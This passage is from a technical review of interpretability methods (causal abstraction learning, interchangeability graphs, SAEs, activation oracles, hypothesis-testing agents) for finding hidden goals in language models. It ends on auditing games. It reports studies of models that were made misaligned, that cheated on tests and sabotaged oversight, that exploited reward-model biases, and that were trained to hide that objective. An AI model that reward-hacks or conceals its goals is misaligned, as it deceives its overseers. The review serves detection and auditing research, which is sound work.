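The methods so far return directions or subspaces, and the investigator must still work out how these relate to one another. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) tries to learn the high-level causal model itself. It assumes that a few hidden factors carry all the effects between many neurons.

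We can describe which neurons directly affect which others with an adjacency matrix A, where Aᵢⱼ = 1 if neuron i affects neuron j. A factor graph routes every such effect through a factor. Neurons feed into factors, and factors feed into later neurons. If Qᵢₖ = 1 means that neuron i feeds factor k, and Rⱼₖ = 1 means that factor k feeds neuron j, then

A = Q ◇ Rᵀ

The symbol ◇ is a Boolean matrix product, so Aᵢⱼ = 1 exactly when at least one factor connects i to j. The Boolean rank of A is the smallest number of factors that can produce A in this way, and Saulus and colleagues assume it is low.

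Here is an example with four neurons and two factors, Z₁ and Z₂:

| Neuron | Row of A (effects on X₁, X₂, X₃, X₄) | Row of Q (feeds Z₁, Z₂) | Row of R (receives from Z₁, Z₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0 0 1 0 | 1 0 | 0 0 |
| X₂ | 0 0 1 1 | 1 1 | 0 0 |
| X₃ | 0 0 0 1 | 0 1 | 1 0 |
| X₄ | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 | 0 1 |

For instance, X₂ affects X₄ because X₂ feeds Z₂, which feeds X₄. Z₁ feeds X₃, which feeds Z₂, so we can also leave out the neurons and write a causal model with two variables, Z₁ → Z₂.

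Saulus and colleagues prove that the factors form a causal abstraction of the neurons, meaning that changing some neurons and then calculating the factors gives the same result as making the corresponding change in the model of the factors. For example, if Z₁ = X₁ + X₂, X₃ = Z₁, Z₂ = X₂ + X₃ and X₄ = Z₂, then the inputs X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 2 give Z₁ = 3 and Z₂ = 5. Forcing X₃ to be 10 changes Z₂ to 2 + 10 = 12. In the model of the factors, the corresponding change replaces the contribution of Z₁ to Z₂ with 10, which also gives 12. The theorem holds whenever a factor graph correctly describes the network and no outside input or noise enters the factors directly.

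It doesn't guarantee that only one such graph exists, so Saulus and colleagues add the anchor assumption. Every factor must have at least one neuron that feeds it and no other factor, and at least one neuron that receives from it and no other factor. In the example, X₁ feeds only Z₁ and X₃ feeds only Z₂, while X₃ receives only from Z₁ and X₄ only from Z₂.

Anchors make it possible to identify the factors from A. Because X₁ feeds only Z₁, the row of X₁ shows exactly which neurons Z₁ affects. The row of X₂ contains the rows of both X₁ and X₃, so X₂ is a mixture. If every factor has its anchors, Q and R are unique except for the numbering of the factors.

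The values of the factors are still not fully determined, because any reversible relabelling of a single factor's values fits equally well. If each factor is a weighted sum of its inputs, only its scale and zero point are undetermined. This improves on the rotation problem because the remaining ambiguity does not mix factors.

In practice, the graph is unknown, so the method learns Q and R together with the functions that connect neurons and factors. It does this by trying to predict each neuron from its supposed causes. Constraints rule out cycles, require anchors and limit the number of connections.

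Saulus and colleagues first tested it on simulated systems with 16 to 128 variables and 3 to 8 factors, where they knew the true factors. When at least one set of functions was linear, the average correlation between learned and true factors was 0.83. Even true factors that they had randomly mixed together scored 0.64 to 0.70 in the settings where they checked, so 0.83 is less impressive than it looks. When all the functions were non-linear, the correlation fell to about 0.63, although a measure that allows for non-linear relationships gave 0.70 to 0.79. They chose among training runs without using the true factors, which is encouraging because Locatello and colleagues' attempts to do this worked badly.

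The researchers also trained five small neural networks, each with 96 neurons in three layers, to tell whether a number below one million is divisible by 6. The expected variables were divisibility by 2 and divisibility by 3, since a person might check these separately. The method learned three factors from 200,000 ordinary runs and 48,000 runs in which the researchers changed one neuron.

The best match between a factor and divisibility by 2 averaged 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1 that allows for non-linear relationships. The average was 0.55 for divisibility by 6 and 0.32 for divisibility by 3. The sum of the digits, which a person would use to check divisibility by 3, scored 0.16, hardly more than the 0.14 for divisibility by 5, which is irrelevant to the task. Saulus and colleagues point out that a low score may mean the networks solve the problem another way. They did not test whether changing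 a factor changes the answer as predicted, so the evidence that these factors are causal variables is weak.

Applying the theory to such a network raises another problem. Every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer, so A splits exactly into only two factors, one between each pair of neighbouring layers. These satisfy the anchor assumption but give no information about arithmetic. The method can find more informative factors because it restricts each one to a single number and limits the connections, but the uniqueness theorem doesn't show that the resulting approximation is the right one.

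A hidden goal would plausibly depend on many activations and affect many others, as a factor does. Anchors are less plausible, because neurons in language models usually mix several variables, so there may be no neuron that responds to the goal alone. SAE features might be better candidates. The investigator must also specify the number of factors, which nobody knows for a language model. The scale is also very different, since the layer outputs of Llama-3.1 8B contain about 131,000 numbers for each token, roughly a thousand times as many as the largest simulation.

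Learning from interventions could in principle expose a goal that is inactive in ordinary text, because changing the right activations might activate it. But in the arithmetic experiment, the researchers changed one neuron at a time, setting it to a value it takes in normal use. That would probably not activate a goal that depends on many neurons.

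## Using failed interventions to find a missing variable

An investigator running a supervised search can find a variable that nobody specified by looking at which swaps fail. A hypothesis with an IIA of 70% may be roughly right for every input, or exactly right for most inputs and useless for the rest. In the second case, whatever distinguishes the two groups of inputs may be a variable missing from the causal model. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li and colleagues develop this idea into a method that uses the failures of one hypothesis to propose a better one.

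### Mapping where a hypothesis works

The method builds on earlier attempts to describe partial success with more than one number. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) studied a BERT model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. They built a graph of 1,000 examples, joining two examples if swaps between them in both directions gave the output their hypothesis predicted. Then they looked for the largest clique, a set in which every example is joined to every other. The hypothesis never fails inside a clique, so the clique's size shows how much of the data the hypothesis explains. Building the graph takes a lot of compute, since 1,000 examples require a million swaps for each variable and location.

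Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger used similar graphs to assign different inputs to different causal models in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025). One of their tasks was a logic problem with 64 possible inputs. When they required every swap to succeed, single causal models covered at most half of the inputs, while a combination of two covered 75%. But they had to write all the candidate models beforehand, whereas Li and colleagues try to learn from the graph which variable to add.

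Their method has four steps:

1. Keep only the inputs that the model answers correctly, so that ordinary mistakes don't look like failures of the hypothesis.
2. Use DAS or another supervised method to find a location where swaps give the predicted output more often than chance.
3. Swap activations between every pair of inputs, join two inputs if the swap works in both directions, and extract dense groups from the resulting interchangeability graph.
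4. Train a classifier to predict which group an input belongs to, and test it on new inputs.

One failed swap would break a strict clique, so in the third step Li and colleagues accept a group if at least 98% of its pairs are connected. Finding the largest such group is computationally hard, so they search greedily. They start from each of the ten best-connected inputs in turn and add whichever input leaves the group densest, until any addition would take it below 98%. They keep the largest group found, remove it from the graph and search the remainder.

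The method selects inputs to produce a high IIA inside a group, so a high IIA there is not a finding. The size of the group is more informative. If every swap independently had a 78% chance of working, both directions would work for about 61% of pairs, and the largest dense group among 500 inputs would probably have only about 20 members. A group of several hundred would mean the failures follow a pattern.

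The pattern can still be trivial, because when the source and the base have the same value of the variable, the swap should change nothing, so a swap that has no effect will pass. Geiger and colleagues guarded against this by requiring each clique to contain at least one pair for which the swap should change the output. Li and colleagues don't describe such a check, which affects how strong the evidence from their three experiments is.

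### Recovering a formula

The most complete test uses GPT-2 Small, which Li and colleagues trained to evaluate a formula about six symbols, t₀ to t₅. The formula depends on three comparisons:

- o₁ is true if t₂ and t₄ differ.
- o₂ is true if t₀ and t₅ differ.
- o₃ is true if t₁ and t₃ are the same.

The correct answer, o₅, is (o₁ and o₂) or o₃. Each comparison is true about half the time. The trained model gets 99.7% of answers right. Its training data contained only inputs and answers, so it might have learned a different formula that always gives the same result, such as (o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃).

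The researchers deliberately began with a hypothesis that contained only the output, o₅. As expected, DAS found o₅ almost perfectly at the end of the prompt. It also found an earlier location, at layer 7, with an IIA of about 78%. A swap that did nothing would score about 53%, so this location carries information relevant to the answer.

We can work out what to expect if it carries only o₃. This is plausible because the model reads from left to right, and t₁ and t₃ come before t₄ and t₅. A swap then replaces o₃ with its value from the source, but leaves the base's value of "o₁ and o₂", which we can call o₄. There are four kinds of input:

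| Kind | o₄ | o₃ | Correct answer | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | false | false | false | 3/8 |
| B | false | true | true | 3/8 |
| C | true | false | true | 1/8 |
| D | true | true | true | 1/8 |

The hypothesis predicts that the model will give the source's answer after every swap. This prediction holds in both directions between A and B, because o₄ is false in both and the answer therefore equals o₃. It fails in both directions between A and C. For example, moving o₃ from A to C leaves the answer "true" because o₄ is still true in C, but the hypothesis predicts "false". Averaged over all pairs, swaps should work 81% of the time, close to the measured 78%. A and B form the largest clique, which contains three quarters of the inputs, and C and D form another.

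Li and colleagues found the same division, with o₄ false in one group and true in the other. If the swap had done nothing, the inputs would have divided by their final answer, with A on one side and B, C and D on the other. The boundary at o₄ is therefore good evidence about the network. The group where o₄ is true adds little by itself, since the correct answer is "true" for every C and D and no swap between them should change it.

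They then trained two classifiers to predict the groups, one from the truth of the three comparisons and one from SAE features at the same location. Both could predict the groups for new inputs, and their predictions mostly agreed.

The division suggested adding o₄ to the causal model, so the researchers repeated the procedure with o₄ as the variable. DAS found it almost perfectly at one location and less well at an earlier one. The graph for the earlier location again gave two groups, and o₁ was false throughout one of them, which suggested splitting o₄ into o₁ and o₂. This second division is weaker evidence than the first because o₄ is always false when o₁ is false, so swapping o₄ within that group should never change the answer. But a separate search found o₁ at this location and o₃ at the location from the first round, which supports both divisions.

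Two rounds produced a causal model in which o₁ and o₂ determine o₄, and o₄ and o₃ determine the answer. Li and colleagues conclude that the network does not use the alternative formula, (o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃). The near-perfect result for o₄ supports this conclusion, because the alternative formula never computes o₄ separately from o₃. However, they report searches only for the variables of the intended formula, and a direct comparison would also require searching for "o₁ or o₃" and "o₂ or o₃".

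They describe this as recovering a hypothesis from scratch, which somewhat overstates the result. They wrote the formula themselves and gave one of their classifiers exactly the comparisons that appear in it. Someone who saw only two lists of symbol sequences would have had to notice what distinguished them. That is manageable here because six symbols allow only 15 pairwise comparisons. Ordinary text offers far more possible distinctions, most of which no one would think to list.

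### Retrieving a name from a list

The second experiment applies one round of the method to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2 2B. Each prompt has ten statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question, such as who filled the cup. The hypothesis is that the model computes the position of the relevant statement and then retrieves the name at that position. To test this, Li and colleagues swapped the whole activation vector at the last token in layer 15.

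Among 512 correctly answered prompts, only 24% of pairs were connected in the graph. The dense group consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements or the last one, and questions about the fourth to ninth statements mostly fell outside it. The group is informative because it mixes several positions, so many swaps inside it should, and do, change the answer.

The researchers then used classifiers to select new prompts for which the hypothesis should hold. A classifier that received only the position of the statement selected prompts with an IIA of 90%, and 81% of their pairs were connected. A classifier that used SAE features selected prompts with an IIA of 98%, and 97% of their pairs were connected. The SAE features therefore seem to contain more information than position alone about when the hypothesis works. However, a classifier can raise these scores by accepting fewer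 prompts, so the comparison is fair only if both classifiers selected a similar number of prompts.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) had already found the weakness in the middle of the list in *Mixing Mechanisms*, by plotting the results position by position. With 20 statements in the prompt, position accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. They also discovered what the model uses there by writing pairs of prompts for which different mechanisms predict different answers.

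In the base prompt of one such pair, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the source prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. Ann comes second in the source, so if the swap transfers a position, the model should answer with the second item in the base, "jam". If the swap transfers the name in the question, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the lexical mechanism, the model should look up Ann in the base and answer "ale". If it transfers a pointer to the answer itself, which they call the reflexive mechanism, the model should answer "pie".

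A pointer to "pie" is hard to tell apart from the finished answer "pie". To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the source's answer to "cod", which appears nowhere in the base. The model did not output "cod" after a swap at the layer where it had not yet retrieved its answer, but it did after a swap one layer later. The earlier layer therefore apparently held a pointer that had nothing to refer to in the base.

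A causal model that combined all three mechanisms matched the language model's probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A causal model that used only position scored 0.44, slightly below the 0.5 scored by assigning every answer the same probability.

The groups that Li and colleagues found show where the positional hypothesis fails, and therefore which prompts to study next, but an investigator would still have to think of the lexical and reflexive mechanisms. In the logic task, the boundary between the groups was the missing variable, whereas here it is the position of the statement, which was already in the hypothesis.

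### Cities that share a language

In the third experiment, Li and colleagues tried to isolate the language spoken in a city from other facts about it, using Llama-3.1 8B and prompts from *RAVEL*. They used multi-task DAS, a version of DAS that also penalizes changes to other attributes, such as the city's country or time zone. This method had performed best in *RAVEL*'s original tests on Llama 2 7B, but here its IIA on held-out data was only 14.3%, and about 10% of pairs were connected in the graph.

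The method extracted a group of English-speaking cities and a group of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of around 98%. The remaining cities had a very low IIA. Li and colleagues conclude that multi-task DAS had reduced language to a few coarse clusters, and that the subspace is faithful within them.

The evidence does not support a conclusion that strong. If both cities are English-speaking, the model should answer "English" before and after the swap, so a subspace with no information about language would pass. Such a subspace would also produce one group per language, with the largest groups for the most common languages in the data. The 98% figure only matches the threshold for forming a group. If swaps between English- and Spanish-speaking cities had worked, the search could have merged the two groups, so their separation suggests that the subspace does not transfer language even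 between these two.

A classifier based on SAE features predicted the groups with 90% accuracy, but this doesn't support the interpretation, because the model's activations at a city's name probably contain information about its language whether or not the chosen subspace does. The features with the most weight in the classifier were only loosely related to the languages, and the researchers found the groups easier to understand by reading the lists of cities.

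To check for this problem, an investigator could build a second graph from swaps that do nothing. Groups that appear in both graphs are not evidence for the hypothesis. This check takes almost no extra work, because it requires only the language model's ordinary answers and the causal model's predictions.

### Starting from a suspicion about a goal

The logic task is encouraging for an investigator who knows a behaviour but not its cause, because the first hypothesis contained only the output. For an odd refusal, the equivalent is a variable for whether the model refuses. The investigator could look for an early location where swapping this variable works fairly often, build the graph, and read the requests in each group. If the groups differ in topic or phrasing, and not just in whether the model refuses, then the topic or phrasing is a candidate variable. Nobody has shown that this works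 on a real refusal, and the logic task is the only one of the three in which the method recovered a full causal model.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a defined task and a candidate hypothesis, and that they tested mostly hypotheses with one variable. An auditor who has only a vague suspicion about a model's goal has no output to predict, so they would first have to turn the suspicion into a question with countable answers. For example, if they suspect that a model favours its developer, they could ask it to choose between two products and use the choice as the first variable.

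The rule of keeping only correct answers then becomes a problem. A choice between products may have no correct answer. When a question does have one, the rule may discard the wrong answers that provide the evidence, as in the earlier example of a model that answers wrongly to avoid embarrassing its developer.

Muratore and Mathis (2026) offer a possible solution in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*. In their method, the investigator lists the possible answers and states how a swap should change them, and the training labels come from the model's own answers. On multiple-choice questions with Gemma-2 2B, the IIA was 90.2% with the correctness filter and 89.3% without it. They also tested science questions, including 111 pairs in which the model had answered the source question wrongly. A subspace trained on the model's own answers transferred the model's wrong answer in 86% of these pairs,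 compared with 72% for a subspace trained on the correct answers.

An investigator could use such labels to build an interchangeability graph for behaviour that has no right answer, though Muratore and Mathis did not try this. Someone would still have to write the list of answers and the rule for swaps. Muratore and Mathis warn that more than one subspace may support the same swaps, in which case the groups could depend on which subspace the search found.

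Rare goals are a more serious difficulty. Suppose a goal affects the model on 1% of prompts, and every swap between one of these prompts and another prompt fails. Just under 2% of all pairs then fail, so the search can add the affected prompts to the main group without going below its 98% threshold. The graph would then show no boundary between the two kinds of prompt. Raising the threshold would help, but building the graph would still take many swaps. If one prompt in 1,000 triggers the goal, an investigator would need about 20,000 prompts to include 20 triggers, and about 400 million swaps to test every pair.

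The investigator can avoid most of this by choosing prompts where the goal is likely to matter, such as a choice between the developer's product and a competitor's. The suspicion must therefore be specific enough to suggest both a question and a set of prompts, but the investigator doesn't need to know which variable inside the model controls the answer.

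## Combining open-ended discovery with supervised tests

An investigator can use an unsupervised method, such as a dictionary, to get a long list of candidate variables, then test a candidate with a supervised method, which is more accurate. Researchers have tried several ways of combining the two.

| Design | What someone has to supply | Where it tends to break |
|---|---|---|
| Discover with a dictionary, then test | A behaviour to rank features by, and a written hypothesis for each candidate | The variable isn't in the dictionary, or nobody recognizes it |
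| Reserve dictionary features for known concepts | A list of concepts with labelled examples | The remaining features may be no easier to interpret |
| Train a model to answer questions about activations | Many training questions with known answers | Its answers can be plausible but false |
| Have agents propose and test hypotheses | A part of the network to explain, and tools for changing it | The agent tests its hypothesis badly |

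### Discover, then test

The most direct combination has five steps:

1. Rank the features of a dictionary by how strongly they are associated with the behaviour.
2. Read the top candidates, and write one down as a variable with definite values and a rule for how it affects the output.
3. Build inputs in which this variable changes while the things that usually accompany it stay the same.
4. Fit DAS or a probe on data that played no part in the discovery.
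5. Test the result on further inputs of a different kind.

The dictionary feature only has to suggest the variable, because DAS then locates it separately.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) carried out much of this procedure on OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad data makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. For example, after training on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. The researchers could measure this behaviour, but they didn't know which variable inside the model connected bad car advice to crime.

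"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o. The researchers ran the original model and nine models that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers. For each feature, they calculated how much its average activation had risen after fine-tuning, averaged over the nine models. They then steered the original model with each of the 1,000 features that had risen most. For the most promising features, they adjusted the steering strength so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent. This left ten features that made the original model misaligned when added and made the fine-tuned models less misaligned when subtracted.

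Four of these ten features ranked 10th, 31st, 55th and 89th by increase in activation, and the other six ranked between 249th and 573rd. A reader of only the top nine descriptions would have missed all ten, so the selection depended largely on the steering experiments.

The strongest of the ten features was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others responded to sarcasm. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm features did cause factual errors. An investigator who had specified a single variable for misalignment would have missed this difference.

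The toxic persona feature also worked as a detector of misalignment. Its increase in activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across the advice and code datasets. When the researchers mixed good and bad training data, misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature's activation had already risen substantially at 5% bad data, when the misalignment score was still zero. Its activation was also higher in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests. That model also had a misalignment score of zero on the main evaluation, but it was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

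However, the detector misses some kinds of bad behaviour. Some models fine-tuned on human-written data gave harmful and slightly incoherent answers without much activity in this feature. Wang and colleagues think these answers probably have a different cause.

This is better causal evidence than the headline study because the researchers intervened on the model's own features. It still falls short of the full procedure in two ways. First, they steered on the same 44 prompts they had used for ranking, although the features did work across several fine-tuned models. Second, steering adds a direction by an amount the researcher chooses, so they had no high-level causal model to predict the answer to each prompt and could not compute IIA. A stricter test would treat the toxic persona as a variable and swap its value between new prompts.

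Wang and colleagues also knew what behaviour they were looking for and could grade it easily. When they ranked features on the fine-tuning data alone, without the 44 prompts, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100. An investigator might have recognized them by reading all 100 descriptions. But the next step is to find which features cause bad behaviour, and the researchers don't know how to do that when nobody has identified the behaviour.

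Reading descriptions can also bring an investigator's prior guesses back into the search. A follow-up, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), takes the 200 features with the largest increases in each domain, then selects among them by hand, favouring descriptions that involve jailbreaks, harmful content, manipulation or mockery, the themes found in earlier work. This is sensible for studying a known effect, but it would probably discard an unexpected cause.

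### A hypothetical example

This case and its numbers are invented. A bank uses a language model to sort complaints. The model should escalate every complaint that has merit and close the rest. Staff notice that it closes some complaints that have merit, but they can't see what these have in common.

An investigator collects 200 complaints that the model wrongly closed and 200 that it rightly escalated. They use half of each group to shortlist 20 SAE features. On the other half, five features still predict wrongful closure after a correction for 20 tests. Two of these have clear descriptions, "formal wording" and "references to official bodies".

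The first feature suggests that the model closes complaints written in a formal style. The second feature is less obvious, but the investigator reads the texts on which it is active and notices that most of them concern matters the bank must report to its regulator. They write down a second variable, whether a complaint is reportable.

Next, they take 100 new complaints with merit and write four versions of each, varying the style and whether the subject is reportable. No version mentions an official body. The model wrongly closes the following shares:

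| | Reportable | Not reportable |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | 84% | 8% |
| Informal | 81% | 6% |

Formal wording fails the test because it changes the rate of wrongful closure by only two or three points. It had predicted wrongful closure because customers tend to write formally about reportable matters. The first check on fresh complaints couldn't reveal this because those complaints contained the same correlation.

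The investigator can now write a high-level causal model, in which the language model escalates a complaint only if it has merit and isn't reportable. To localize reportability with DAS, they need pairs that distinguish it from the final decision. The most useful pairs look like this:

| | Has merit | Reportable | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | yes | yes | close |
| Source | no | no | close |
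| Base with reportability from the source | yes | no | escalate |

The model closes both complaints in an ordinary run, so swapping a subspace that held only the decision would leave the answer at "close". The investigator fits DAS on pairs of complaints about loans and cards, including other kinds of pair, and tests it on complaints about insurance. On held-out pairs like the one above, the swap produces "escalate" 88% of the time.

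To check that the model normally uses this subspace, they replace its contents with the average for complaints that aren't reportable. The share of reportable complaints wrongly closed falls from 82% to 12%, and other decisions hardly change. Doing the same to random subspaces of equal size has no effect.

The investigator now has good evidence that the model uses reportability, but not of why it does. The model may have a goal of keeping the bank's official figures low, or it may have copied employees who closed such complaints. Another variable could explain the 12% of swaps that failed, and the investigator could look for it with an interchangeability graph.

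Supervised tests can eliminate a wrong candidate but can't suggest the right one, so if the dictionary had contained no feature related to official bodies, the investigator might have rejected formal wording and had no other candidate to test.

### Reserving features for known concepts

Another approach combines supervised and unsupervised features in one dictionary. The designer reserves some features, called slots, for concepts that already have names, and leaves the rest free to represent whatever else is in the activations.

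Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, argue for using labelled concepts when training SAEs, because ordinary training doesn't guarantee a feature for any particular concept. In one SAE for Llama 3, the best single feature detected a concept with 75% accuracy and the next best was only five points worse, so no single feature had isolated the concept. Their method, G-SAE, adds a conditioning loss to the reconstruction loss to tie one feature to each labelled concept.

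AlignSAE, which Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) developed around the same time, first trains an ordinary SAE and then continues with a longer loss:

L = λ₁‖h − ĥ‖² + λ₂‖z‖₁ + λ₃CE(z_c, concept) + λ₄‖corr(z_c, z_f)‖² + λ₅CE(V(z_c), answer)

Here h is the activation vector, ĥ its reconstruction, z_c the reserved slots and z_f the free features. The first two terms are the usual reconstruction error and sparsity penalty. CE is cross-entropy, which is low when a prediction gives high probability to the correct label, so the third term trains the correct slot to be the most active. The fourth term penalizes correlation between the slots and the free features. The last term trains a small network V to predict the answer to the question from the slots alone. The λ values weight the terms.

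Yang and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 fine-tuned on invented biographies, using slots for six relations such as birth date and university. When they amplified the university slot during a question about someone's birth date, the model often gave the person's university instead. At the best layer, 85% of such changes produced exactly the right answer. Without the correlation penalty, only 5% did, even though the right slot was still the most active about 70% of the time. So being able to read a concept from its slot was not enough to control it. Yang and colleagues also warn that the match between slots and concepts comes from the supervised training and need not reflect how the model organizes them.

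Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TaxoSAE*, extend the method to concepts arranged in levels, such as cow, mammal and vertebrate. They stack one SAE per level, each reading the reconstruction from the level below. The combined loss adds up the losses for all the levels k:

L = Σₖ (L_SAE + λ_taxo L_taxo + λ_comp L_comp + λ_tc L_tc + λ_tf L_tf + λ_val L_val)

L_SAE covers reconstruction and sparsity, and L_taxo trains the slots for the taxonomy. L_comp trains separate slots for the other part of the question, such as which property of the cow it asks about. L_tc penalizes correlation between the taxonomy slots and these other slots, and L_tf penalizes correlation between the taxonomy slots and the free features. L_val trains the slots to predict the answer.

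Only the lowest level needs labels. The probability of each higher concept is the sum of the probabilities of the concepts below it, and the concept with the largest total becomes the training target. For example, if the slots for cow, antelope and eagle have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, mammal gets 0.6 and bird gets 0.4, so the target is mammal.

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on two taxonomies, one of facts about people and one of animals, each with 18 concepts at the lowest level. Their largest gain in swap success over the best alternative was from 16.3% to 41.8%, for middle-level relations, such as changing a question about employment into one about family. Other gains were much smaller. Swaps of the lowest-level relations succeeded 84.7% of the time, against 81.8% for features chosen from ordinary SAEs using labels. For classes of animal, the figures were 27.6% and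 25.5%.

They also tested 24 animals that had not been labeled in the SAEs' training. The middle level gave the right class for 63.9% of questions, compared with 26.0% for features from ordinary SAEs and 16.7% by chance. This shows that the slots can generalize. For example, a question about a beetle can activate the insect slot without any training on beetles, although the researchers had already named and trained that slot. The lowest level had no option for "none of these", and there the SAE often gave the nearest known animal, such as "cow" for "pig".

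These results don't show that the free features can find anything new. Each level of TaxoSAE has 10,000 of them, but in these experiments they only help reconstruct the activations. The correlation penalty might make them easier to search by removing what the named concepts already explain. But it might also weaken the evidence for a hidden variable that often occurs with a named concept, such as a goal that is active mainly when the developer is mentioned.

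A direct test would leave one known concept out of the labelled list and ask someone to find it among the free features. The experiment on unseen animals comes closest, but it reads the named slots rather than the free features. For these animals, the highest score among the lowest-level slots was typically about half its usual value. Low scores might therefore help an investigator find prompts involving something without a slot, though the investigator would then have to identify it.

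### Models that answer questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make one by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study. A prompt to the oracle contains a question and a row of placeholder tokens. After the second layer, the researchers add one activation vector v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

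h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

This gives the added vector the same length as h, so the oracle can read vectors of very different sizes.

The oracle learns from about a million examples of three kinds. Some are questions about the instructions a model has received, such as what tone it should use. Others are yes-or-no questions made from labelled classification tasks, such as whether a sentence is positive. In the rest, the oracle has to predict the words just before or after the activations, which requires no human labels because the original text contains the answer.

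Once the oracle is trained, an investigator can ask it about things its training questions didn't cover. The oracle was trained with supervision to describe activations in words, but no one has to specify the hidden variable. Its answer may also suggest a variable for which an SAE has no feature.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this on models fine-tuned with facts about 100 invented people. They gave each model only a name and asked its oracle questions such as what the person's favourite food was. Oracles for the open models answered about 14% of questions correctly, compared with 5% without oracle training, and the oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35%. The oracles therefore recovered some information that wasn't in the text, and they also did fairly well in audits of planted secrets. But most of their answers about these people were wrong, and an investigator without the facts couldn't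 have told which ones. Karvonen and colleagues note that the oracle often answers even when its confidence is low, because they didn't train it to express uncertainty.

A true answer can also mislead. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) discusses text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activations and bases its answer on that text. Any reader of the text might have guessed the same answer, so it isn't evidence about what the model computes. To discourage this, Bauer and colleagues wrote training questions about the later part of a model's reasoning and supplied activations only from the earlier part. The new questions made the oracle's answers more specific, which at first led to more invented details. Further changes to training raised the oracle's score for avoiding invented details from 69% to 85%, but Bauer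 and colleagues say false answers are still frequent.

Asking the oracle the same question repeatedly and keeping only answers that agree improves accuracy. On a task where the oracle had to name a secret word, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers and kept only cases in which at least eight agreed, 94.3% were right, but they kept just 19.4% of the cases. An unusual goal might well be among the discarded cases. Agreement also can't reveal an error that the oracle makes consistently, such as always describing what a typical assistant would want.

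An oracle's answer is best used as a hypothesis. The answer is in words, so the investigator doesn't have to interpret a feature, but it doesn't show which part of the activations led to it. The investigator still has to build counterfactual inputs and localize the variable separately.

### Agents that propose and test hypotheses

Researchers can also have language-model agents both propose explanations and test them by writing and running their own experiments. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) built such an agent, HyVE, to explain circuits, the sets of attention heads and MLPs that carry out a task. The agent examines one component at a time. It records the component's activations or attention patterns, then proposes a role for it and writes code to test the proposal, for example with an interchange intervention. If the test refutes the proposal, the agent uses the result to make another.

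Khan and colleagues tested it on 84 small networks trained to follow known programs, with 163 components in total. One network outputs the fraction of symbols so far that are "x". An MLP marks each "x", and an attention head averages the marks. The agent sees some inputs and outputs and learns which components matter, but not what they do.

With four different language models, the agent chose the right one of five general roles for 67% to 79% of the components, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common role. Detailed descriptions were harder, with average scores between 0.25 and 0.59 out of 1. The agent identified the overall task in 25% to 83% of cases, depending on the language model.

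The stronger models usually based their first hypotheses on what they had observed. More failures came from testing, when the agent's plans left out necessary checks, its code didn't run, or it reached no conclusion. Newer models will probably write better code, but a test that runs without errors can still fail to rule out another explanation.

Khan and colleagues also tested the agent on a circuit that Llama-3 8B uses to add three numbers. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent explained eight of the ten components correctly. But researchers had already published an analysis of this circuit, so the agent might have drawn on memory. The small networks reduce this risk, which is one reason Khan and colleagues used them.

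In all these experiments, someone had already located the circuit and chosen the task. An agent looking for a hidden goal would first need candidates, perhaps from a dictionary or an activation oracle. It could then write and test many more hypotheses than a person. More false hypotheses would also pass by chance, so the investigator would need a final set of test inputs that the agent never sees.

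## Finding hidden goals: results from audits of planted behaviours

Researchers test methods for finding hidden goals with auditing games, in which one group plants a behaviour in a model and another group tries to identify it without being told what it is.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes an influential game of this kind. The audited model's hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models. A reward model learns to predict people's ratings of answers, and developers use its scores to train a language model. Reward models make mistakes, and a language model can learn to exploit those mistakes instead of giving answers that people prefer.

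The researchers planted the objective in three stages. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes these stages and largely repeats them with Llama 3.3 70B. The model was first trained on synthetic documents about 52 invented biases of reward models, such as giving high scores to recipes that contain chocolate or answers that end by recommending a film. It was then trained to exploit most of these biases, and finally to keep the objective secret when questioned. Both groups left five biases out of the second stage. After that stage, the replicated model also exploited these five more, although it had only seen descriptions of them, so it seems to have acquired a general objective and not only a list of habits.

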